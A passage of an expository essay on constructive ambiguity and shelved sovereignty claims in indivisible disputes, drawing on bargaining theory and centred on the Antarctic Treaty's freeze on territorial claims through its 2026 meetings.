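# Constructive Ambiguity and Shelved Sovereignty Claims in Disputes That Cannot Be Divided

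## What makes a dispute indivisible, and how an agreement can leave it open

Constructive ambiguity is a diplomatic technique in which negotiators choose wording that each party can sign while keeping its own reading of the disputed point. Governments use it, and the related practice of shelving a claim, when neither side will divide what they are disputing, most often sovereignty over territory. The agreement leaves open who is right so that the parties can go ahead with other business, such as fishing, trade, scientific research, a ceasefire or local government.

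Diplomats have used such devices in Antarctica, around the Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands in the East China Sea, over Taiwan, in Northern Ireland, between Israel and the Palestinians and in eastern Ukraine. The Antarctic arrangement has lasted more than sixty years, but others broke down within a decade. The same devices might in principle work in a newer rivalry, between states that each want control of the most capable AI systems, including superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work). Whether they could depends a good deal on why some disputes are hard to settle by ordinary bargaining.

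### Why a bargain should normally beat a war

War destroys lives and property, so two governments that foresee its outcome ought to be able to agree on something close to that outcome and avoid the destruction. The political scientist James Fearon (1995) modeled this argument in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. States A and B dispute a territory whose value is 1. If they fight, A takes everything with probability *p*, and whoever wins, A loses an amount *a* and B an amount *b* from the fighting. War is then worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. Any division that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* leaves both better off than fighting. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range, and it always exists because *a* and *b* are both above zero.

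He illustrates it with two players who must divide $100. Each can instead pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each player, so both do better with any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69.

The result rests on three assumptions. Both sides must accept that there is one true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. Neither side may prefer an even chance at everything to a certain half. The thing in dispute must be divisible finely enough that some available settlement falls inside the range.

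An indivisible issue is a stake that the parties cannot or will not split, share or trade for compensation. A throne, for example, goes to one prince or another. War between sensible governments becomes possible when the stake is indivisible. If any settlement must give everything to one side, the side that would get nothing prefers peace only when its losses from fighting would be at least as large as its expected gain. At even odds, it would fight unless those losses came to at least half the value of the prize.

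Fearon himself doubted that indivisibility explains many real wars. He argued that most international disputes have many dimensions, and that one side can pay the other when the object itself cannot be divided. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Where an issue really has only two outcomes, the parties could still take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to allocate construction contracts. Before the Franco-Prussian War, which grew out of a quarrel over the Spanish crown, the rival candidates could in theory have reigned in alternate years. Nobody seems to have proposed this, and Fearon suggests that alternating kings would have broken too many conventions to be workable at home. He therefore traced most apparent indivisibility to domestic politics,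 particularly nationalism, which made land much harder for leaders to trade than it had been for the princes of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

That left two explanations that he found more convincing. One is that governments have private information about their own strength and resolve, which they have reason to hide or exaggerate. If each player in his example is sure of winning, fighting looks worth $80 to both, and no split of $100 can satisfy them. The other is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one expects the other to break it later.

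A commitment problem can make a dispute look indivisible. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. Handing them over was physically easy, and Finland might have preferred losing them to the Winter War that followed. But the Finns believed that Stalin would use the improved position to press for more. Fearon notes that this kind of commitment problem arises only when even the smallest feasible transfer of land would sharply change the military odds. Otherwise, the parties could adjust the border gradually.

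### A lottery in place of a split

Powell (2006) went further in *War as a Commitment Problem*, arguing that indivisibility is not a separate cause of war. Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a territory that cannot be divided. A would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would destroy a fraction *d* of the territory's value. War is then worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. If the states instead drew lots for the territory with the same odds, the draw would be worth *p* to A and 1 − *p* to B, which is more than war is worth to either.

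Fearon had mentioned random allocation and alternation in passing. Powell showed that the point about lotteries holds for any way of settling the dispute that uses up resources, however complicated, as long as the two sides agree about the odds. For every such contest, there is a lottery that gives each side the same chances without using up resources, and both sides should prefer it. He compares it to binding arbitration, which litigants choose because it is cheaper than a trial with similar prospects. But arbitration is useless if the loser can go to court anyway. No court has the power to hold a state to the result of a lottery, and a government that loses territory in a draw still has an army to fight for it. On Powell's account, the problem is a lack of enforcement, and "indivisible" is a misleading name for it.

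The logic seems right, but it is less clear that the model accurately describes the disputes people call indivisible. It assumes that a claimant cares only about its chance of ending up with the territory, and not about whether it wins the territory by lot or holds it by right. Many claimants do care about that difference. A government that has told its citizens for decades that an island is theirs would have trouble explaining why it had agreed to toss a coin for it, even before the toss, when nobody had yet broken any promise. Powell grants that states may bargain harder over some issues than others, and considers this an interesting question, but not one that explains war.

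### How politics and belief make a stake indivisible

In *Constructing Indivisibility* (2009), Stacie Goddard, a political scientist at Wellesley College, starts from that neglected question. She argues that bargaining theorists define the problem away, and that indivisibility can be a social fact even when nothing physical prevents a division. She also objects to scholars who derive indivisibility directly from ethnic or religious attachment, because politicians use identity strategically and the same identity can support different demands.

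Goddard's own account is that territory becomes indivisible through the way leaders justify their claims to it. Leaders choose arguments that will win support, but those arguments appeal to some audiences and repel others. They can build ties between the two camps, so that each can recognize the other's claim as legitimate, or they can tie a leader to supporters who will accept no such recognition. When the latter happens on both sides, negotiators arrive with incompatible claims and the territory has become indivisible, though none of them may have intended it. In an earlier article, *Uncommon Ground* (2006), she applies this account to Ulster and argues that indivisibility there resulted from the way politicians fought for support over Irish self-rule, and could have been avoided. In a later post about her book, quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009), she listed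 Taiwan alongside Jerusalem, Kashmir and Northern Ireland.

Ron Hassner, who studies conflicts over holy places, gives more weight to belief. In *To Halve and to Hold* (2003), he argued that what believers hold about sacred sites sets them apart from other land and makes them indivisible. He also thinks coexistence works only at small folk sites that matter little to the religions concerned. *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* disputes his view, drawing on evolutionary and cognitive approaches to religion for a more hopeful assessment.

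In *The Path to Intractability*, Hassner (2006) asked why disputes over land of little strategic or economic value so often get harder to settle as they age. He attributes this to changing perceptions. Over time, people come to see the disputed territory as a single whole, its boundaries become more sharply defined, and substitutes for it become harder to find. He thinks one can forecast which young disputes will become intractable from how the parties first see the territory and from the physical obstacles to expanding and settling there, but he considers it impossible to predict when a dispute will be resolved.

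Goddard's and Hassner's arguments have somewhat different implications for postponing a claim. If public justification locks leaders into their claims, as Goddard argues, an agreement that spares them from restating those claims could leave room for a later settlement. If age itself makes a dispute harder to resolve, as Hassner argues, postponement could make settlement less likely. Both could be true of the same case, and the effect of postponement would then depend a great deal on what the parties say and do while the claim stays open.

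### Ways of leaving a claim open

The six-point agreement between Egypt and Israel of November 1973 is an example of constructive ambiguity. Israeli forces had surrounded Egypt's Third Army near Suez, and the UN Security Council had demanded that they return to the lines of October 22, but Israel refused. The agreement committed both sides to immediate talks to settle "the question of the return to the October 22 positions", within the framework of a wider agreement on separating the two armies. Egypt read this as a demand for withdrawal, while Israel read it as a duty to negotiate about separating the forces, with no particular line to return to. This ambiguity allowed both sides to sign and the talks to continue.

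Parties that shelve a claim are more open about their disagreement. They agree, in writing or only by word of mouth, to leave the claim undecided for a time, without giving it up, while other business goes on. Neither side has to pretend that the text supports its position, so the text doesn't need a double meaning. But each side has reason to fear that years of quiet cooperation will later count as evidence that it let its claim lapse. A without-prejudice clause addresses this risk by providing that nothing in the treaty, or done under it, strengthens or weakens any party's claim. Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty is the best-known example. Negotiators can also write parallel statements, a joint document in which each side sets out its own position without endorsing the other's, as the United States and China did in much of the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972.

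None of these devices settles what the parties may do while the claim stays open, such as whether they may station troops, drill for oil or build. Provisions called conduct rules settle those questions. An agreement can be exact about conduct even when it is vague about ownership, so the two should be judged separately.

Constructive ambiguity differs from strategic ambiguity, which is one government's deliberate silence about what it would do, such as whether it would fight. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, and the United States has long declined to say whether it would defend Taiwan. In neither case has a counterpart signed anything, and the silence works by keeping others guessing. An article in YaleGlobal on Russian foreign policy makes a similar distinction. It says that ambiguity adds to risk when one government practices it alone, but can help negotiators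 end talks on a good note and avoid escalation when all parties accept it. Its examples of helpful ambiguity include the Minsk agreement on eastern Ukraine, though that case shows that consent at the signing does not guarantee much afterward.

Careless drafting can also produce a text with two meanings, and it may be impossible to tell from the words alone whether anyone intended this. Security Council Resolution 242, adopted after the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, called in English for Israel to withdraw from "territories occupied in the recent conflict". There is no "the" before "territories", so Israel could argue that it had to leave only some of them. The French version has the definite article, and Arab governments relied on it to argue that Israel had to leave them all. Lord Caradon, the British diplomat who sponsored the resolution, appears to have left out the English article on purpose.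 Negotiators who leave such a gap deliberately know that the other side reads the text differently, and can plan for it. If the gap is accidental, they discover the disagreement when somebody acts on it, and may well take it for bad faith.

Constructive ambiguity and shelving let each side keep claiming the whole without going back on its word, while a real compromise decides the disputed point. In a compromise each side gives something up, as when they draw a border down the middle or one sells territory to the other for cash, and afterward neither can claim the whole without breaking the agreement.

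The parties to an ambiguous agreement continue to argue over its meaning after they sign it, and someone has to manage that argument. Pehar (2010), in *What does it mean to negotiate an ambiguous peace agreement?*, treats it as a conflict of beliefs about what the text says, which the parties can in principle resolve by reasoning. They would have to read each other's interpretations charitably and build a shared set of beliefs from which to resolve the unclear passages. He illustrates this with the bargaining that followed the Dayton, Good Friday and Oslo agreements. This is demanding advice for people who were recently at war. It also assumes that the parties want to remove the ambiguity, but in a dispute over sovereignty the ambiguity may be the only thing they have agreed on.

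Most accounts credit the phrase "constructive ambiguity" to Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state who mediated the 1973 agreement, but the documentation is thin. A *New York Times* column by Bill Keller from September 2012, often cited for the attribution, describes it only as "a phrase attributed to Henry Kissinger". The usual accounts of the 1973 talks say that he used the term frequently, but do not point to a dated speech or memorandum. The phrase was in print soon after. Time's *The Uses and Abuses of Ambiguity* applied it to the Camp David accords of 1978, a framework that Egypt and Israel both hailed while disagreeing about what it included. Kissinger may well have popularized the term, but the claim that he coined it, though plausible, has little evidence to support it.

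### A worked example

This invented example illustrates when shelving can keep the peace and when it cannot. Two states dispute a territory. Owning all of it is worth 100 to each, and neither will accept money in its place. Each has an even chance of winning a war, but fighting would reduce each state's payoff by 15. War is therefore worth 50 minus 15, or 35, to each.

If the territory is awarded to one state, the other gets 0 and will fight, because fighting is worth 35 to it. A lottery is worth 50 to each state before the draw, but afterward the loser holds 0 and has the same army as before, so it too would rather fight for 35. Taking turns, with each state holding the territory for half of the period, also fails. At the halfway point the remaining value is 50, and the state in possession would get nothing by handing the territory over and 10 (25 minus 15) by fighting, so it refuses. The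 state due to go second anticipates this refusal, expects only 10 from the whole arrangement, and fights at the outset for 35. All three schemes fail for the reason Powell gives, which is that at some point one state has to accept nothing and no one can make it do so.

Now suppose that the two sides shelve the question of ownership and share the use of the territory, say its fishing grounds and its trade, which is worth 40 to each. Together they get 20 less than the territory would yield under a single owner, and each gets less than it could expect from the lottery. But 40 is more than the 35 each could expect from fighting. Since neither side ever has to accept 0, neither would gain by fighting at any point, so the peace needs no outside enforcer.

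The margin is small. If quarrels over access cut the value of shared use from 40 to below 35, both states would prefer war, however carefully the agreement was worded.

A change in power can do the same damage even if the benefits stay the same. Suppose that halfway through the period, the odds shift to 80:20 in favor of one state, the riser. The territory has 50 of its value left, and shared use has 20 left for each side. War is now worth 25 to the riser (80 percent of 50, minus 15) and shelving is worth 20, so it fights. The other state, the decliner, can foresee this from the beginning. If it agrees to shelving, it will get 20 in the first half and then −5 from the war (20 percent of 50, minus 15), for a total of 15. Giving up the territory without a fight at the halfway point would leave it with 20. War at the start, while the odds are even, is worth 35. So the decliner attacks at once,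 even though the odds have not yet shifted and both states are still doing better under shelving than they would in a war.

In this example, shelving can survive a shift in power to 70:30, at which point war and shelving are each worth 20 to the riser. Any larger expected shift brings the war forward to the first day. The limit would be higher if war inflicted greater losses. With losses of 20 or more on each side, the riser would have no reason to fight even after a shift to 80:20. In general, shelving needs a status quo that both sides can tolerate and no large expected shift in power between them.

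This assumes that the shares of 20 and 20 are fixed. If the parties could adjust them, they could avoid this particular war. The decliner could take 25 in the first half and 15 in the second, while the riser took 15 and then 25. Each would get 40 overall, and the riser would have nothing to gain by fighting at the halfway point. An arrangement that lets the parties revise the benefits can therefore survive changes that would break a rigid one, even if the claim to ownership never changes.

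Revision has limits too. Powell found that bargaining breaks down when what the rising side could secure by force grows, from one period to the next, by more than the surplus that peace preserves. In his model, patient states bargain over many rounds, and power shifts once, after the first round. If war would destroy a tenth of the territory's value, it becomes unavoidable once the expected shift in the probability of winning exceeds about 11 percentage points.

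The invented territory gives the same result if the initial balance is more lopsided. If the decliner starts with an 80 percent chance of winning and ends with 20 percent, war at the start is worth 65 to it and 5 to the riser. Peace can bring the decliner at most 55, which is all 40 of the first half's shared income plus the 15 left in the second half after the riser takes the 25 it could get by fighting. The decliner therefore attacks. Both would prefer a division of 70 to the decliner and 10 to the riser over war, but the riser, once strong, would have to settle for 10 when it could take 25.

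## The Antarctic Treaty's freeze on territorial claims

The Antarctic Treaty shelves seven territorial claims without deciding any of them. Twelve governments signed it in Washington on December 1, 1959, and it took effect in June 1961. The article that suspends the claims has fewer than 200 words, but it followed more than a decade of naval quarrels and failed proposals. It depends heavily on the treaty's rules of conduct.

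### Seven claims on one continent

Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom each claim part of Antarctica, mostly as wedges that narrow toward the South Pole. Australia claims about two fifths of the continent, and no country claims one large sector facing the Pacific. The serious trouble was on the Antarctic Peninsula, where the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlap. The peninsula reaches toward South America and is the warmest part of the continent and the easiest to reach. *National Interests and Claims in the Antarctic*, an article from the treaty's early years, calls it the most coveted part.

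The United States made no claim and recognized no one else's. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes had announced that policy in 1924, arguing that discovery gives no title without actual settlement. But American expeditions had explored large areas, and Washington reserved the right to claim land later based on that exploration, which lawyers call having a basis of claim. The Soviet Union also reserved its rights. In June 1950 it told seven governments that it would not accept any regime for Antarctica decided without it, and cited the voyage of two Russian navigators around the continent in the early nineteenth century. The United States and Russia still maintain a basis of claim, according to Arctic Portal's *International Agreements*.

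The law of territory made the rivalry worse. A state can gain title to unoccupied land by governing it over a long period, and it can weaken its claim by letting a rival do the same without protest. The British case, as *Antarctic Claims* summarized it in 1948, rested on countless acts of occupation and administration, most of them in the previous 40 years. Huts and post offices therefore counted as evidence of title, which gave claimants a reason to build them and to protest when rivals did.

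Argentina set up a base on Deception Island in December 1947, although Britain already had one there. Two months later President Gabriel González Videla of Chile became the first head of state to visit Antarctica, sailing to the peninsula and denouncing British imperialism there. Argentina sent eight warships the same month. In March 1948 Argentina and Chile jointly proclaimed their rights in a "South American Antarctica", though they could not agree on the border between their own claims.

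In January 1949 the three governments told one another that they saw no need to send warships south of 60 degrees that season, apart from customary movements. They renewed the statement every year until the treaty took effect. This reduced the danger at sea but did not restrain the parties on shore. On February 1, 1952, Argentine servicemen at Hope Bay, near the tip of the peninsula, fired warning shots at a group of Britons, and Britain sent a warship that landed marines there three days later, according to *Antarctic Treaty System*, an encyclopedia article. In 1953 British forces arrested two Argentine servicemen at a hut on Deception Island.

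Britain offered in 1947 to take the dispute to the International Court of Justice, but Argentina and Chile refused. In May 1955 Britain filed applications against both of them anyway. The court can hear a case between states only if both accept its jurisdiction. Neither Argentina nor Chile did, so the court removed the cases from its list in March 1956. Powell's point about arbitration between states applies here at an even earlier stage, since the two governments could prevent a ruling and never had to defy one.

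### From a five-year truce to a treaty

The idea of suspending the claims came from Chile. In 1948 the United States proposed to internationalize Antarctica, first through a trusteeship and then through a condominium, in which the claimants would pool their sovereignty. Most claimants disliked the plan. In July an American official, Caspar Green, went to Santiago to discuss it and met Julio Escudero Guzmán, a law professor and former legal adviser to the Chilean foreign ministry. Escudero suggested that the interested countries issue a joint declaration freezing their existing legal rights for five or ten years.

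Chile put a version of this in writing that October, in a note that the US ambassador summarized in *The Ambassador in Chile (Bowers) to the Secretary of State* (1948). The note rejected the condominium and proposed that governments exchange scientific data and declare that new bases and expeditions in the far south could not strengthen anyone's future claim. The agreement would last five years or more, to allow time to study a final solution. Germán Riesco, the foreign minister, told Bowers that no Chilean government could abandon the claim without seriously clashing with public opinion. This resembles the lock-in that Goddard describes, which Escudero's plan avoided because it did not require any government to give up its claim.

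The United States was slow to accept a moratorium. *Memorandum of Conversation* (1949) records Benjamin Hulley, who handled Antarctica at the State Department, telling a British diplomat that most replies to the American plan had been negative. Hulley did not yet know whether the United States would adopt Chile's idea of a moratorium. His government was still considering announcing its own claim, and he worried that this might provoke the Soviet Union into making one immediately. Hulley's *Memorandum by the Officer in Charge* (1950) shows that by January 1950 the department had drafted its own revision of the Chilean text and wanted to present it to the other governments. It then hesitated to circulate the draft, partly because countries left out of the arrangement might cause trouble later. The plan stalled after the Soviet note arrived in June.

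The International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research program from July 1957 to December 1958, brought twelve countries to Antarctica and served as a trial run for setting claims aside. At a planning conference in Paris in 1955, Argentina and Chile accepted the program's recommendations on where to put stations, on condition that these were temporary measures and did not alter the territory's existing status. The American diplomat Paul Daniels later described the understanding as a gentleman's agreement. Under it, the Soviet Union opened a station in the sector Australia claims, and the United States built one at the South Pole, where most of the claimed sectors meet.

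The understanding had no force beyond the research program, and the Soviet Union did not intend to leave when the program ended. The claimants had not agreed on any type of international administration, according to a State Department paper in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1955–1957*. In 1956 India tried to put Antarctica on the agenda of the UN General Assembly. It withdrew the item under pressure, mainly from Latin American governments, but the prospect of a UN debate gave the countries already active in Antarctica another reason to settle matters among themselves.

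In May 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower invited the other eleven countries to negotiate a treaty that would freeze the legal position for as long as the treaty was in force. Diplomats held about sixty preparatory meetings in Washington, and the conference ran from October 15 to December 1, 1959. Escudero's moratorium was central to the resulting treaty, but he had proposed a pause of five or ten years before a final settlement, and the treaty has no end date and no plan for a settlement. Some American experts thought the freeze unwise because the United States would give up the chance to turn its expensive expeditions into a formal claim.

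### Article IV, clause by clause

Under the first paragraph of Article IV of *The Antarctic Treaty*, which the United Nations published in 1961, a government concedes nothing by joining. The paragraph lists three ways the treaty may not be interpreted.

Under paragraph 1(a), which covers the seven claimants, a party that joins the treaty does not renounce any right or claim to sovereignty it had "previously asserted". Argentina could therefore sign alongside Britain, agree to let British scientists work on the Antarctic Peninsula, and keep telling its citizens that the peninsula is Argentine.

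Paragraph 1(b) protects states that had made no claim but might have grounds for one, above all the United States and the Soviet Union. The treaty neither renounces nor diminishes any basis of claim that a party "may have", whether from its own activities, those of its nationals, or anything else. The word "may" allowed Australia to sign without admitting that Soviet exploration had created any rights, and the Soviet Union to sign without proving that it had.

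Paragraph 1(c) preserves each party's position on whether to recognize others' claims. Without it, a lawyer could have argued that the United States accepted Australia's claim by negotiating with Australia over the territory. The paragraph also protects existing recognition, so Britain and New Zealand can continue to accept each other's claims.

Under the second paragraph, no activity that takes place while the treaty is in force can be a basis for "asserting, supporting or denying" a claim or create rights of sovereignty. The word "denying" protects claimants from the argument that years of foreign activity have extinguished their title. The final sentence bars new claims and the enlargement of existing ones.

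Zhongshan, a research station that China opened in 1989 in the Australian sector, shows how the two paragraphs work together. Without the treaty, China could keep staff there for decades, issue permits, run a post office and eventually cite all this as evidence that it governed the area. Australia would have to protest immediately and repeatedly, and might feel obliged to send police or marines. Under Article IV, China's years at Zhongshan cannot support a Chinese claim, and China could not lawfully announce one anyway. Australia cannot strengthen its own claim by building a bigger station nearby, but China's presence does not weaken that claim either, so Australia can let the Chinese scientists work.

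Setting up a station, which used to support a claim to land, can now help a country gain a vote at the treaty meetings. Any country that accedes to the treaty gets a vote once it conducts substantial scientific research in Antarctica, and the treaty gives setting up a station as an example of such research.

The freeze applies only to acts since 1961, so the huts of the 1940s keep whatever legal weight they had. It also doesn't stop governments from making symbolic gestures. In late 1977 Argentina flew a pregnant woman to its base at Hope Bay, where its servicemen had fired the shots in 1952, so that an Argentine citizen would be born there. Under Article IV, the birth in January 1978 had no legal effect on the claim, but it was presumably meant for an audience at home.

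The arrangement is also asymmetrical, because seven states keep claims that appear on their official maps and no other state may add one. In the terms set out earlier, Article IV is a without-prejudice clause more than constructive ambiguity, since the parties disagree openly. But it lets them interpret the same conduct differently. When Australia applies its criminal law to an Australian at an Australian station, it can regard this as governing its territory, while the United States can regard it as a state policing its own citizen.

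### The rules that go with the freeze

The treaty is much more exact about conduct than about ownership. Article I bans military bases, fortifications, maneuvers and weapons tests. It permits soldiers and military equipment to support research, which suited countries whose navies ran their polar logistics. Article V bans nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste.

Article VII backs these bans with inspection. The states with a vote, called consultative parties, may each appoint observers, who may inspect any area, station or installation at any time, as well as ships and aircraft where they load or unload. Observers may also fly over any part of the continent. Every party must give advance notice of its expeditions and of any military personnel it sends. Inspectors ordinarily need permission from the state that owns the territory, and asking for it in Antarctica would have raised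 the question of ownership. Because the treaty grants the right to inspect, inspections can take place without deciding who holds title. The *Host Country Communiqué* from the 2026 treaty meeting (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026) reports that the United States inspected Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations, among other sites, in January 2026.

Article VIII settles jurisdiction only for observers, exchanged scientists and the staff who accompany them, who answer only to the courts of their own country. For everyone else, the parties reserved their positions and promised to consult immediately if a dispute arose. An Argentine court could in theory claim authority over a foreign tourist in the Argentine sector on the ground that the tourist was in Argentina. Governments have mostly avoided the problem by dealing with their own nationals. In 1959 hardly anyone outside the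 Article VIII groups went to Antarctica, but almost 120,000 tourists visited in 2024–25, according to GMA News' *Antarctic talks fail to better protect emperor penguins*.

Measures take effect only when all the consultative parties entitled to attend the meeting have approved them. This protects the freeze, because no group of states can vote to abolish or enforce a claim over another consultative party's objection. Under the treaty, a dispute also goes to the International Court of Justice only with the consent of every state involved. Amendments need unanimity too. Since 1991 any consultative party has been able to demand a conference to review the treaty, but none has done so. A state unhappy with the result could withdraw only if an amendment approved at such a conference had not entered into force within two years, and its withdrawal would take two more years to become effective.

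### Fish, minerals and the seabed

Scientists can share a continent without knowing who owns it. Resources are harder to share, because somebody has to license the fishing or drilling and somebody collects the money. The treaty barely covers resources. It refers to conserving living resources, and Article VI promises not to affect anyone's rights on the high seas, but states disagree about where the high seas begin. If Australia owns its sector, it has a coast there and controls the adjacent sea. If nobody owns the sector, there is no coastal state and the high seas may begin at the shore.

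In 1980 the parties dealt with this by adopting wording that has two meanings. The Convention on the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources covers the Southern Ocean well north of 60 degrees south, including the waters around islands such as Kerguelen, which everyone accepts as French. The convention protects any right or claim to exercise coastal state jurisdiction within its area. A claimant can read this as covering the waters off both these islands and the part of the continent it claims. A country that recognizes no claims can read the same words as covering only the islands, since in its view there is no coastal state farther south. Lawyers call this the bifocal approach. It works because hardly anyone has to act on either reading, since a commission in Hobart, Tasmania, sets the fishing rules by consensus and each government polices its own ships.

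In 2008 a federal court in Sydney ordered a Japanese company to stop whaling in waters off the part of Antarctica that Australia claims. Japan does not recognize the claim, and the company ignored the order. The Australian government had earlier warned the court that asserting jurisdiction might upset other treaty parties. It made no attempt to enforce the order, and so the ambiguity over sovereignty survived.

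The prospect of mining put more pressure on the arrangement. After six years of talks, the parties adopted a minerals convention in Wellington in June 1988. It would have allowed mining under strict conditions, overseen by a commission and regulatory committees on which the claimants had guaranteed places. It needed the claimants' ratification, and in 1989 Australia and France announced they would not sign. Both governments wanted mining banned completely on environmental grounds. Australian ministers also objected to terms that would have let others mine the sector Australia claims without guaranteeing Australia royalties. The convention never entered into force.

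The environmental protocol that the parties signed in Madrid in 1991 replaced the 1988 minerals convention. It prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research, so the parties no longer needed to agree on who should issue mining licenses. The ban has no expiry date, although press reports often say that it ends in 2048. The protocol took effect in January 1998, and once 50 years have passed, any consultative party may call a review conference. Lifting the ban would then require, among other things, a binding legal regime for mining already in force and ratification by three quarters of the consultative parties, including all 26 that had that status in 1991. If a change adopted at the conference has not taken effect within three years, a state may withdraw from the protocol. OSW, a Polish government-funded institute, judges in *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent*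 (2026) that China's main economic interest is currently in fishing, but that it may turn to minerals after 2048.

The law of the sea created another difficulty. Coastal states that want rights over the continental shelf beyond 200 nautical miles must submit data on its outer edge to a UN commission by a deadline. Leaving out an Antarctic coast might suggest that a claimant was giving it up, but including it might look like enlarging the claim, which Article IV forbids. In 2004 Australia submitted its Antarctic data but asked the commission not to examine them for the time being. The United States, Russia and several others wrote that they recognized no claim there, and the commission did not examine the data. Norway later did much the same as Australia. Britain, France and New Zealand left Antarctica out but reserved the right to submit data later. Argentina included its sector in 2009 without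 asking for a delay, and the commission declined to consider that part.

The claimants argue that a continental shelf belongs automatically to whoever owns the coast, so charting its edge is not a new claim. Other states reply that no one owns the coast. Both positions are coherent. By refusing to look at the data, the commission prevented a confrontation between the two sides and in effect improvised a second freeze, half a century after the first.

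### Deadlock in 2025 and 2026

Antarctic diplomacy has been going badly, though the disputes are about krill, penguins and which countries take part in decisions. For some years a conservation measure had spread the krill catch over several parts of the fishing grounds around the peninsula, but it lapsed after China and Russia blocked its renewal. Daily Maverick's *Japan repeats transparency fiction at global thermostat Antarctic Treaty consultative meeting* (2026) quotes the minutes of the 2025 treaty meeting, which record several parties' concern that the lapse had led to the region's highest catch in decades.

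The Hobart commission did no better in October 2026, when governments left without new marine reserves or revised fishing rules (Heilprin, 2026, *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*). Many of them had wanted a reserve covering the western side of the peninsula (Heath, 2026, *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*). China now seems to have its own proposal after a decade of blocking other countries' reserves. *China's Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name* (Walters, 2026) also describes a Chinese attempt to rewrite the ocean's conservation rules along lines that Russia had promoted.

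The treaty's consultative parties met in Hiroshima from May 11 to 21, 2026. Most wanted to list the emperor penguin as a specially protected species, after the International Union for Conservation of Nature classed it as endangered the month before. The Japanese chair, Hideki Uyama, told reporters that China "strongly opposed" the listing and that Russia had sided with it. China accepted that the birds were at risk but considered the listing premature.

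The meeting also failed to agree on giving votes to Canada, Belarus and Türkiye. Applications are supposed to depend only on scientific work, but Ukraine has blocked Belarus since Russia's full-scale invasion, and China and Russia have blocked Canada. India wanted all three admitted or none, according to the Odessa Journal, and Yevhen Dykyi, the head of Ukraine's National Antarctic Scientific Center, compared this to the tactics of terrorist regimes. *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* reported that Ukraine also accused Russia of detaining a Ukrainian scientist. Lowy Institute's *Antarctic diplomacy hits another iceberg* adds that many delegations had instructions to limit or avoid contact with the Russians, which makes it hard to bargain with a government that readily uses its veto.

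The parties in Hiroshima still carried out routine work, creating two protected areas, revising the management plans of thirteen others and welcoming the American inspection report. Russia and Ukraine both attended and spoke sharply to each other, but neither challenged the meeting itself. The previous meeting, in Milan in 2025, also adopted measures, which the UK government's *The Antarctic Treaty* (2026) presented to Parliament.

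Because decisions require consensus, any government whose consent is required can keep the ban on mining in place, but it can also block new limits on krill fishing and tourism, which are legal. The same veto makes the freeze on claims hard to undo and the system slow to deal with anything that was small or absent in 1959. So far this has harmed wildlife more than Article IV, and no government in these disputes has tried to base a claim to land on its station or its fishing. But the commission and the treaty meetings give governments some benefit for not pursuing their claims. If those bodies stop producing anything of value, claimants may become less patient.

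### Was there ever much to fight over?

Sceptics can reasonably say that the freeze has held because Antarctica was not worth a fight. It had no native population to govern or displace, and nobody had found minerals that could be mined at a profit. Some British officials thought so in January 1948, when the Treasury complained that the Colonial Office had not explained when strategic points on the peninsula could ever be valuable. The Treasury was far more worried about the sale of British-owned railways in Argentina, worth £150 million. A state that grows stronger also has little to seize there, which removes the danger in the earlier example of a shift in power.

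This argument has considerable merit, but governments at the time acted as if something was at stake. They sent warships, fired shots and rejected every proposal that affected their title. US officials in 1948 believed that the sovereignty dispute could lead to war. Washington and Moscow each had a large stake in keeping the other from using the continent for military purposes, but a ban with inspections could achieve this without anyone owning the land.

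The Falklands War of 1982 offers a rough comparison. Britain had once administered the Antarctic Peninsula together with South Georgia, an island that Argentina also claims. The treaty applies only south of 60 degrees south, so it covers the peninsula but not South Georgia. Argentina seized the Falklands and South Georgia, and Britain retook both in a war that killed about 900 people. The fighting did not spread to the peninsula, where the two countries had rival bases and claims, and both remained in the treaty. This suggests that Article IV may have helped prevent fighting there, but it does not isolate the article's effect, because the Falklands had some 1,800 inhabitants who wanted to stay British and the peninsula had none.

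The history of mining further complicates the sceptics' case. When minerals began to look valuable in the 1980s, the parties tried and failed to agree on how to share them, then banned their extraction. Low stakes helped the freeze survive, but the parties also deliberately kept the stakes low. It is uncertain whether they could do so again if extraction became cheap, because there is no recorded case since 1961 of a government having to give up large, accessible mineral wealth to preserve Article IV.

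Critics also consider Article IV unfair because it preserves claims from the age of empire and forbids new ones, so countries that were colonies when those claims were made can never make their own. India had already raised some of this complaint in its 1956 initiative. Malaysia took it up at the United Nations in the early 1980s, arguing that Antarctica belonged to all humanity and that a small group of countries had no right to run it. Many African governments objected in particular to apartheid South Africa's membership. The Heritage Foundation's *Antarctica Should Remain Off Limits to United Nations Meddling*, written during the minerals talks, defended the system, arguing that any UN member could join and any that showed a scientific interest could obtain a vote.

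That defense is only partly convincing. Voting members have to pay for a serious polar research program, which most poor countries cannot afford, and the veto over new members has lately had more to do with alliances than with science. But the claims bring their holders very little. A claimant cannot exclude foreign scientists, collect rent from their stations or strengthen its title by staying longer. The claims are also not all colonial in the same way, since Chile and Argentina present theirs as inherited from Spain and defended against British imperialism. A treaty that declared every claim void would have answered the critics better, but the seven claimants would not have signed it. China and India became consultative parties in the 1980s. Malaysia continued its campaign for longer and acceded to the treaty in 2011.

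## The Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands and an unwritten agreement to shelve

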